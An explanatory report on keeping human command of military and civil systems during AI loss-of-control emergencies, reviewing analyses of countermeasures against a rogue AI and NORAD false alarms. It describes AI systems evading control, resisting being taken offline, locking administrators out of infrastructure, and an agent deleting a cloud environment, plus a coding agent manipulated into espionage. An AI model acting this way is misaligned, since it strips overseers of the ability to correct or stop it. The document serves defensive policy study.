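# Human control of military command and control systems under AI-enabled disruption

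## What it means for humans to hold command

Command and control is the authority to direct armed forces or government agencies, together with the people, procedures and equipment leaders use to exercise it. It covers both a general moving a brigade and a health minister telling hospitals to clear their wards. Plans for an emergency that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or worsens usually rest on the premise of human command, the assumption that legitimate human leaders can still learn what is happening, decide, give orders and be obeyed.

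Definitions of command tend to describe a right, so they do not settle what it means for humans to hold command. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes Niven's military definition of control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, including responsibility for implementing orders. A commander can hold all of that authority and still give orders that have no effect.

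### One order, link by link

Suppose a radar picks up an aircraft that is heading for a capital city and not answering its radio. The radar is the sensor, the first link in the chain. Duty officers assess the track by comparing it with flight plans and telephoning civil air traffic control, then judge whether the aircraft is lost, hijacked or hostile. An officer with the necessary authority decides to send up fighters. Headquarters attaches proof of origin to the order, and before acting the squadron authenticates it, which means checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it. Radio, cable or satellite links transmit the order, and the pilots execute it by taking off. They then report what they see, and the duty officers assess that report in turn, which makes the chain a loop.

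The report back comes last, but the commander needs it to choose the next order. A commander who hears nothing cannot tell whether the order got lost, the squadron refused it, or the pilots flew and found no aircraft, and each case calls for a different order.

Engineers in safety-critical industries have studied such loops for decades with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats an organisation as a set of controllers and the things they control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI developers, and its four questions about how a loop fails also apply to the squadron. The officer may give a bad order despite having a correct picture, or because the picture is false or late. He may give the right order, but a jammed radio or a cratered runway blocks it. Or the squadron may receive a valid order and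 respond in a way nobody expected.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that layered control systems containing AI can create danger even when every component behaves as intended. For example, if radar software discards slow objects as birds, as designed, and officers respond to every track on their screens, as instructed, a slow drone can still cross the border without anyone making a decision about it.

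### Civil command

A military order passes down a single hierarchy in which refusing a lawful order is an offence. In civil government, a minister can instruct officials in her own ministry but needs a legal power to compel anyone outside it. Emergency powers provide some of that authority. They are laws that let a government do for a limited time what ordinary law forbids or leaves to others, such as requisitioning vehicles or closing roads. Courts or legislatures can usually review their use.

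In many countries, private companies run much of the electricity, telecommunications and banking systems. The person who carries out a government order is then an engineer with her own employer, contract and rulebook. Chin and colleagues describe how an organisation steers people it cannot direct at every moment. A delivery company, for example, sets limits and incentives for its drivers and leaves the driving to them. Governments steer infrastructure companies in much the same way, using licences, regulators and fines. This works well enough over months, but in an emergency lasting hours a minister depends on the cooperation of strangers, and an engineer who takes a call from someone claiming to speak for the government may have no agreed way to verify the claim.

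*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks from advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical electricity transmission company that uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes about the layout of the grid. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and during a period of strain the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. The operator, who has too many alarms and too little time, accepts it. The action shifts stress onto neighbouring systems, other software reuses the same wrong information, and the company and its vendor lose time settling who is responsible for the fix. The government keeps all its legal powers throughout, but it may not yet know that there is anything to give an order about.

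When command authority is dispersed, an attacker cannot stop a country from issuing orders by disabling a single headquarters. The disadvantage is that nobody can quickly direct all of the country's forces.

### Nuclear weapons and the always/never requirement

Nuclear forces add a layer of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems for warning of attack, deciding on nuclear use and passing the order. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that no known arrangement has a literal button that fires the missiles. In every known case, the national leader or leaders decide, and a human chain of command carries the decision to the people who operate the launchers. That chain must get a properly authorised order through and prevent a launch without one.

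Nuclear planners use the phrase "always/never" to mean that the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. A conventional army can tolerate a fair number of lost or mistaken orders, but one failure of either kind in a nuclear force could ruin the country that owns it.

Ensuring that officers act on valid orders conflicts with ensuring that they never act on false ones, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose each officer fails to act on one in a hundred valid orders and wrongly acts on one in a hundred false ones, and that officers make these errors independently.

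| Who must act for a launch | Valid order fails | False order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two officers | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Either of two officers | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring a second officer to agree makes a wrongful launch a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a real order fails. Letting either officer act alone has the reverse effect. Other launch rules and controls involve the same trade-off. A code or lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew whose codes have not arrived. Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance in case they lose contact with their superiors, keeps retaliation possible after an attack on the capital but allows more people to start a war. Launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming weapons land, also keeps retaliation possible,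 but the warning may be false.

The last row of the table suggests that the trade-off is not absolute. Requiring any two of three officers to act, instead of relying on one, cuts both kinds of failure from 1% to 0.03%, and better engineering can also reduce both. But the extra officers help only if the three fail independently. If one forged message or faulty display deceives all three, the extra two add no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning a single fault or compromise that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. A government is more exposed to such failures if it runs the same AI software at several links of its chain of command.

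### The right to decide and the power to decide

Nominal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the ability to get the decision carried out. In ordinary times the same people usually hold both, so the distinction seems pedantic. Official promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern nominal control.

Lin describes a hypothetical command chain in which AI handles every step from the satellite and radar data up to a recommendation, marked as highly confident, which the national leader then accepts or rejects. This arrangement technically satisfies a promise to keep a human "in the loop". Yet the leader knows only what the machine has supplied about the situation, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt. The leader keeps some effective control because he could still refuse,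 but he has no basis for knowing when he should.

Control can also become nominal because of failures lower in the chain of command. A president who understands the situation and decides well has only nominal control if the order never leaves the building. Effective control can also pass to someone with no right to it, such as an intruder in a power company's network. Thapa and colleagues pose this question for infrastructure operators: when systems are compromised, do humans, AI or adversaries control outcomes?

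### Four conditions for being in control

In a fuller account, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. No one controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen anyway. From this definition they derive four conditions for effective control, all of which a commander needs.

Humans who hold command must first be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues mention a government that still exists but can no longer legislate because it cannot convene, perhaps because of a pandemic. A commander under such a government might have troops, fuel and working radios but no lawful instruction about whether to fight.

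The second condition is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which is the chain of command in its simplest form. They describe this loop failing when a commander comes under surprise attack. Her sensors and troops are working properly, but reports pour in, there are many possible responses, and she searches for the best one under time pressure without reaching a decision.

The next term is "requisite variety", which comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It means having enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances the environment produces. A missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may still fail against a thousand arriving together. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force had aircraft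 but operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

The fourth condition is that subordinates' goals must fit the commander's. This can fail even when every subordinate obeys. For example, a unit told to slow the enemy might blow up a bridge that another unit, told to counter-attack, was about to cross. Both units followed their orders, but the commander has lost control of the battle. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal, would also be a subordinate in this sense. An agent told to cut the cost of supplies may cancel the reserve stocks that the commander was counting on.

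These conditions interact. Chin and colleagues argue that binding subordinates more tightly to a superior's goals usually leaves them fewer options when something unforeseen happens. The always/never problem is an extreme case. A launch crew that will act only on a perfectly verified order is very well aligned, but it cannot retaliate if nobody is left to send one.

### Losing control without anyone gaining it

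Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without machines acquiring it, though discussions of AI often picture a transfer from one to the other. This can happen if AI creates more trouble than people can handle or breaks something their control loop depends on. They cite courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges get less done even though no AI system runs the courts. A flood of convincing false reports could slow a headquarters in the same way.

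They report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They suggest that a similar fault in trains or internet services could keep a government from meeting. The incident itself was far from a failure of command, because the service they name, AWS Cost Explorer, is a tool customers use to examine their spending, and losing it would not stop a cabinet from meeting. It does show that an agent with ordinary permissions and no hostile purpose can disable a working system for half a day.

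People can then make matters worse. In another of their scenarios, an AI monitoring system on a tense border becomes too unreliable to use. The government feels that it has lost control and sends battle-ready troops to fill the gap, which the neighbouring state takes for aggression. The fault was modest and repairable, but the attempt to regain full control brought war closer.

Chin and colleagues accept the objection that a definition this wide makes loss of control common, since even a broken thermostat would count. They answer that one must always ask who has lost control, and at what level. A ship, for example, can lose control of several flooded compartments and stay afloat. For a chain of command, the useful question is whether a failure at one link stays there or spreads upward until it affects a goal the country cannot do without.

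### What "loss of control" usually means

AI researchers mostly use "loss of control" for something more drastic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it is narrow, and takes it to cover only catastrophic or existential cases, which need a different kind of response. The term has this meaning below.

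The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes loss of control more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI agent that ignored a stop command for an afternoon would arguably meet this definition but fall far short of the narrower one. Because definitions vary, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, divide loss of control into three grades: "deviation" for harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. They also found that American defence documents use the phrase for quite different events, including an adversary gaining control of a weapon and interference with command and control, so an officer and an AI researcher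 could agree that there is a risk of "loss of control" while meaning entirely different things.

None of the AI definitions covers a government that cannot get its orders obeyed. Hackers could cut a cabinet off from its army while every AI system in the country worked as its users intended. An AI system could also escape its developers' control while ministers, generals and the communications between them functioned normally. The premise of human command would then still hold, and the government could at least try to respond.

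### Three threats to command

A foreign state can use AI to attack another country's chain of command. The nearest documented case in Chin and colleagues is espionage. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that an allegedly state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into carrying out a large part of a spying operation on its own, at a pace no human team could match. Stealing information does not by itself sever command. Their example of physical damage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which is not known to have been built with AI. A state attack that combined the two, with AI running an operation against the equipment through which orders take effect, is a plausible extrapolation from these cases.

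An AI system can also go rogue, meaning that it acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers or users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that actively undermine control from people passively ceding control to them, and it refers to evidence that present systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Accidents such as the one at AWS resemble this threat but do not quite fit it, since the agent there had received the permissions it used.

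Insiders are also a threat. The Singapore document notes that humans might deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems, and Thapa and colleagues include attackers with inside help among the threats to infrastructure operators. An officer or official with genuine credentials could use AI to write plausible orders, alter the reports that reach a minister, or do alone what once required a group of accomplices. Authentication gives little protection against insiders because their credentials are real.

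The threats can overlap. In the hypothetical case of the electricity company, the attacker could be a foreign service, a disgruntled employee of the vendor, or both together. The operator would see the same bad recommendation if the AI assistant had gone wrong by itself, but the government would need a very different remedy in each case. It can threaten or bargain with a foreign state, but it has to isolate or shut down a malfunctioning AI system. It has to withdraw an insider's access, and the insider may be the person responsible for doing so.

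## How analyses of AI loss of control depend on human command

Governments have begun to include AI emergencies in their disaster plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A rogue AI or a hostile state might start by attacking a ministry's telephone lines, which an earthquake would bring down only by chance. The main analyses of how to respond to loss of control concentrate on what to do to the AI system and give little space to whether anyone could still issue the orders.

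*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines some of the most drastic measures: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that attack other AI. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, chose these options because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He defines loss of control fairly loosely, as AI systems operating outside human control in ways their developers or users did not intend, but he considers only catastrophic cases in which the AI has spread around the world or is likely to.

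Vermeer assumes human command before he compares any options. In his analysis, somebody has already determined that the AI poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. To get that far, officials would have had to detect the system, understand what it was and convince the people entitled to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which RAND rehearsed this stage separately, with a simulated committee of the National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

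Vermeer draws his description of the AI from a RAND study of extinction risk that he wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, also in 2025. An AI that threatened human existence might be so closely integrated with key systems that it could affect both computers and the physical world. It might also be able to survive without human maintainers and have goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale. This integration matters most for command, because the key systems could include those that carry a government's orders. None of Vermeer's conditions for using the three options covers that possibility.

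### A nuclear pulse

The aim of exploding a nuclear warhead at high altitude would be to wreck the electronics on which a rogue AI runs. The explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden high voltages in wires and antennas on the ground. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the small components connected to it.

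The pulse weakens quickly away from the centre. A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection.

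Vermeer sets out four conditions for the pulse to be a sensible choice:

- It must damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that matter.
- The United States must have enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
- The pulse must harm the AI's prospects more than it harms humanity's efforts to survive.
- Other nuclear powers must be unlikely to respond with a massive nuclear attack of their own.

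He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all of these would hold, especially if the effect had to be global.

The list omits a working chain of command, although each of those nuclear detonations would need an order to pass down the whole nuclear chain. Senior officers would have good reason to question an order to fire dozens of warheads over neutral and allied countries. The crews also could not fire all the warheads at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown interval to recover between explosions. The chain of command would therefore have to keep working while the earlier pulses damaged its communications.

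Two of the conditions indirectly concern human command. In discussing harm to humanity, Vermeer warns that if the AI could recover, it would be extremely counterproductive to cripple the computing, telecommunications and power that people might need to fight it. He also writes that without communication between governments and credible signals of intent, the detonations would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The American president would therefore need to reach foreign leaders and convince them of an extraordinary explanation when they might reasonably suspect any message of being forged.

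Part of the military chain of command might survive the pulse. One standard Vermeer cites, issued by the US Department of Defense in 1999, covers shielding for ground-based command facilities that perform critical and urgent missions. It seems much less likely that the pulse would spare every power company, hospital and police force that would then need instructions.

### Shutting down the internet

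An internet shutdown would be meant to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating the copies. Vermeer describes three places where people could try to impose a shutdown.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses each can reach. A small group of firms, known as Tier 1 providers, owns the backbone that connects the other networks. If all of these providers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Nobody publishes a definitive list of them, and most are probably outside the United States.

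The domain name system translates names that people can read into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which gives the US government more leverage over the root servers than over the internet backbone. But many servers lower down keep copies of the root records, so if the root servers stopped working, most lookups would probably fail only after about a day.

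The physical connections are harder still to disable. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks join, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. But a full disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it physically impossible on any useful timescale.

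For the routing and domain name options, his first condition is that the US government, acting alone, can take control of the organisations involved simultaneously. He describes control of the backbone providers as the ability to dictate what an organisation does. This amounts to effective control, and it is the closest his conditions for these options come to a chain of command. He treats it as something the government would have to acquire, and he calls it the main difficulty of the routing option. The other conditions concern speed and technique, such as whether the AI could find its own routes or use numerical addresses without the domain name system. He suspects that a highly capable AI could do both.

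If Washington took control of a company, it would still have to command civilians, and would depend on private engineers being willing to break the network they maintain. An American order has no force over a Swedish operator, so that request would presumably have to go through the Swedish government. Even if the right engineer received a genuine order and carried it out correctly, other companies' software could undo the work. Vermeer notes that monitoring systems would detect such a large routing disturbance and probably trigger automatic rollback or filtering.

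A successful internet shutdown would contain the AI but leave it running. People would then have to eradicate it by other means and, as Vermeer remarks, coordinate that effort without the internet. He notes that industrial control, public safety and military functions all depend on the internet. A government that cut the AI off from its copies could therefore also lose contact with its own agencies.

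### AI tools that hunt other AI

Vermeer also considers two speculative kinds of software. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power to deprive the rogue AI of it. "Hunter/killer AI" would search infected systems for the rogue AI and remove it. He rates such tools as more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, partly because a government could run a hunter/killer on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever capacity it could find.

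One requirement for the hunter/killer is that it stay under human control or be effectively aligned with humans. Vermeer doubts that this is compatible with winning, since a tightly controlled tool may lose to an opponent without such constraints. He treats a kill switch for digital vermin as desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. A commander might therefore have to release digital vermin that nobody could recall.

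This requirement covers control over the tool but not the officials who would release it. They would have to decide when to release it, define what counts as a target and check whether it was working. If the rogue AI could falsify reports from infected machines, the officials might not be able to tell whether the hunter/killer had succeeded.

Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, such as tools first, then a shutdown to stop the AI spreading again, and the pulse only as a last resort. Each step would make the next one harder to command. After shutting down the internet, a government would have to decide on nuclear detonations with fewer sources of information than it had when it released the tools. Vermeer concludes that unilateral action at short notice is unlikely to succeed, and that planning with other countries beforehand would make local, regional and national responses possible.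 That would reduce the dependence on one order from Washington, but many more authorities would have to coordinate their actions.

### Who gives the order

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, comes closer to addressing authority. He separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which humans lose control through interactions between systems or long dependence on them. How much human commanders must do during an incident depends on which type it is.

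For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down rapidly when readings leave the safe range. No minister has to approve these cut-offs at the time. For incidents involving an adversarial system, he proposes escalating measures, each requiring higher-level approval than the last, because such a system adapts to whatever its opponents do. People keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

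He then divides containment into three classes according to how much infrastructure it disrupts.

| Class | Measures against an adversarial AI | Measures in an accident | Who has to authorise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | The developer or facility, generally without outside help |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing power, international response | Emergency shutdowns, splitting up national networks | Regulators for accidents; authorities at national-security level for adversarial incidents |
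| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries | The highest political level |

Class 2 could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence that the threat is real, as well as the highest political approval. Yet he leaves detection and verification outside his framework and holds that the response should still work when both perform badly. That may be true of a kill switch in one data centre, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a decision to turn off a continent's electricity. He also concedes in a note that leaders are unlikely to reach high confidence quickly.

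In the same note, Gruetzemacher gives his most direct answer to a broken chain of command. He suggests that there may need to be protocols for defaulting to Class 2 without further instructions if nobody can coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure. Elsewhere he allows for automatic circuit breakers with extreme thresholds, in case an incident has already damaged people's ability to contain it. Both ideas resemble pre-delegation in nuclear forces and carry its risks. A storm, a software fault or a cut cable can break contact, and if power stations shut down whenever they lose touch with the capital, an enemy could cause a blackout just by interrupting communications. Gruetzemacher recognises the danger of false alarms and therefore considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2. The default protocol would be an exception, but he has not worked out its details.

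Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, spread responsibility more widely than Vermeer does. Their *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They want AI developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols and prepare for rapid containment. They recommend that governments protect employees who raise the alarm and consider making developers report incidents. They also call on developers, ministries and government AI safety institutes to coordinate better across sectors and borders.

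Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. This matters for command because a plan with several responsible parties needs a rule for when authority passes from one to the next. Without one, a developer may keep trying to fix the problem privately while officials wait for a report. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines the US federal government, also emphasizes monitoring, identifying threats and preparing plans.

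### Decisions made before the emergency

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants important decisions made before a crisis. Its playbook, by Stix and colleagues, advises deployers and policymakers to restrict three things before an AI system goes into use: the setting in which it works, the resources it can reach, and the actions it is permitted to take. For instance, a system that transcribes old documents for an army needs no access to targeting software, and if it never gets that access, nobody has to revoke it in a crisis. Stix and colleagues would rule out direct AI control of nuclear weapons regardless of benefits or safeguards.

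They do not expect such restraint to last, because they think economic and strategic pressure will push capable systems into more dangerous settings with wider permissions, until a single malfunction could cause loss of control. They call for "wide-reaching" and "easy-to-enact" emergency plans for that situation, but do not assign anyone the authority to enact them. As in the always/never problem, a plan that is easy to enact may be just as easy for an intruder or a frightened official to start.

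A scenario from Kalra and Boudreaux, discussed by Stix and colleagues, illustrates the dependence on people. An AI system locks the human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working. Recovery begins when people take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance. The administrators have lost their passwords, but someone can still reach the equipment, knows what to disconnect and has permission to do it.

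Gruetzemacher wants to build that kind of access into infrastructure. Large power systems would keep a physical shutdown that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them would require two people to prove their identity in person. Autonomous robots would periodically need new cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that humans control. This check would be built into hardware so that software could not override it.

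The rule for robots requires authorisation to keep them running, whereas stopping a machine usually requires an order. If command fails and no authorisation arrives, the robots stop, so a government can keep control of them even when it cannot send orders. The rule works less well for equipment that would cause a disaster by stopping, such as a hospital ventilator or a missile defence battery under attack. It also gives an attacker a single, very valuable target, because whoever captured the authorising infrastructure could keep every robot running or halt them all.

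### Analyses that give up the premise

Gruetzemacher attributes the scarcity of work on managing loss-of-control incidents to a widespread assumption that they cannot be managed, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If a superintelligent system would defeat any human response, there is little point in asking who should authorise one, and all effort should go into prevention.

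The premise that humans hold command can also fail without a fight. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, people entrust AI systems with military coordination, which makes the scenario one of two military cases in the literature that Stix and colleagues reviewed. An AI in that position does not need to break into the chain of command, and orders to contain it might have to pass through the AI itself. Gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one function after another for years, leads to the same result more slowly, and a circuit breaker may never trip because no single day looks abnormal.

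Gruetzemacher replies to the fatalists that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligence cannot get round, so they do not have to outwit it. He takes this approach from other RAND work on safeguards. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay that responds to RAND's optimism about such safeguards, adds that if they worked they would also protect against a rogue state, or a company using an obedient AI to seize power. Gruetzemacher's reply is strongest for defences that operate without instructions, such as a lock that cannot open remotely, which is useful even if the cabinet cannot meet. Most of the measures in his Classes 1 and 2 still need one person to give an order and another to carry it out.

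There is some reason to think nuclear command is too well insulated for an AI to reach. In every known country, as Lin observes, a human chain carries the decision to the launchers, and the American standard for shielding command facilities is older than any of these plans. But among Vermeer's options only the pulse would use that chain, and he thinks it a highly unattractive one. An order to close an internet exchange or a power station would have to reach a private company, quite possibly by ordinary telephone, and the insulation of the nuclear forces would not protect that call.

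### What one shared failure does to a chain

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the response plans leave out. Suppose an order to contain a rogue AI depends on five links: warning, decision, authentication, transmission and execution. If each link works 90% of the time and fails independently of the others, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the plan fails about four times in ten even though each link is reliable.

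If there is also a 30% chance of a common-cause failure, in which one compromise defeats all five links together, the order gets through only if that compromise is absent (a 70% chance) and all five links then work as before (59%). The chance that the order gets through is therefore 0.7 × 0.59, or about 41%.

| Chain of five links | No shared compromise | 30% chance of a shared compromise |
|---|---|---|
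| Each link works 90% of the time | 59% | 41% |
| Each link works 95% of the time | 77% | 54% |
| Every link works perfectly | 100% | 70% |
| 90% links, each with a backup open to the same compromise | 95% | 67% |
| 90% links, each with a backup the compromise cannot reach | 95% | 84% |

With the shared compromise, better links can raise the chance of success to at most 70%. Without it, giving every link a second, equally reliable channel raises the chance to 95%, whether or not the two channels have anything in common. With it, the same backups yield 84% if they can survive what brought down the original channels and 67% if they can't, so a second data link that uses the same supplier's software helps much less than a courier would.

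Officials cannot work out the chance that all five links will work from the links' average reliability unless they also know which failures occur together. If they test each link separately on a quiet day, when the compromise is absent, they measure 90% per link and expect all five to work 59% of the time, which is too high. Even if their tests included the compromise, each link would score 63%, and multiplying the five scores would give 10%, which is far too low.

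In practice, such a compromise could be a set of stolen credentials or a faulty update to software that several agencies use. The internet also has some large shared dependencies. Vermeer quotes an estimate that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through a collection of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. He also describes secure versions of the routing system in which networks trust certificates that trace back to a few authorities, so one compromised key could invalidate a whole tree of certificates. He is looking for places where a government might stop a rogue AI's communications, but the AI or a hostile state could use the same list to stop the government's communications.

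Accidents seldom affect all five links at once, but an intelligent attacker would look for a fault that the links share. Percentages that assume the links fail independently are therefore a poor guide to an adversarial incident. The 30% in the example is not based on evidence, and the figure for a real government might be much smaller or larger. None of the response analyses offers an estimate.

### Delay

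A commander whose order fails by chance can send it again if there is time. In the example with independent links, three attempts raise the chance of success from 59% to 93%, provided that the attempts are also independent. A shared compromise that lasts through every attempt limits the chance to 65% after three attempts, and to no more than 70% however many times the order is repeated, because resending the order does not remove the compromise.

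Delay can rule out repeated attempts. If one attempt takes four hours, from the warning to the report that the order has worked, and the AI will have spread beyond reach in six, the government has time for only one. Its chance of success is then back to 59%, or 41% with the compromise, however well its equipment would have performed over a week.

Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window for acting after a highly capable system has started operating independently, while it still depends on computers that people can identify. Once it has spread to consumer devices or unknown machines, the Class 1 measures may have no definite target. He adds that some incidents could unfold faster than humans make decisions. Yet the most severe measures would tend to be the slowest, because measures higher on his ladder need more evidence and more senior approval, and a shutdown of the root servers would need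 about a day to take effect.

The chain also has to work more than once. Containment only holds the AI in place, so lifting it too early would let the threat return. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that has hidden parts of itself on household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and revives it when the restrictions ease. Leaders would have to order the containment, then the search, then the restoration of networks and power, and know each time whether the previous order had succeeded. With one attempt at each, the original chain of independent 90% links would complete all three orders about 21% of the time. The later orders would also have to travel over whatever communications still worked after containment.

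## Warning of attack and finding out who is responsible

Before leaders can order a response to an attack, someone has to warn them and they have to believe the warning. Governments have worked on this problem longest for nuclear missiles, which strike half an hour or less after launch. The best public records are American and cover 1979 and 1980, when a series of false alarms led senators, the Pentagon and congressional auditors to investigate.

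### How a missile warning reaches a leader

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites first detected the infrared glow of a burning missile motor. Ground radars then picked up the missile, within minutes if a submarine had fired it from near the coast and several minutes later if it was an intercontinental missile. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, which engineers call dual phenomenology, so a false signal in one would usually not appear in the other. For example, sunlight can resemble a rocket flame to a satellite's infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo.

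The next step is fusion, in which computers combine the sensor reports into an estimate of how many missiles are coming and where they will land. In 1980 most of this happened at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could check NORAD's conclusions against it.

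Officers assess ambiguous data in up to three conferences. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts compare their data, and NORAD's commander judges whether North America faces a threat. If the commander thinks it might, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions to help bombers and command aircraft survive. A missile attack conference adds the president, but none had been held by October 1980.

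An article in War on the Rocks explains that NORAD also weighs the sensor data against the political situation before it passes an assessment upwards. This spares leaders large amounts of raw information, but it leaves them only minutes to decide after they first hear of an attack.

The American system now has more than 200 components by some estimates, but *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes much the same flow. Decision-support systems combine warning data with intelligence to help commanders weigh possible actions, and the results then feed into the targeting databases. An early mistake can therefore reach the list of targets as well as the president's briefing.

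Most alarms go no further than the first conference. In the 18 months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences. They counted another 147, about two a week, that officers called to examine a possible threat to North America. None of these threats turned out to be an attack. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference.

| Date | What set off the alarm |
|---|---|
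| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a submarine-launched missile |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer system |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted NORAD's messages to the other command posts |

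The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, of the White House national security staff, about the October alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### What the officers checked

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

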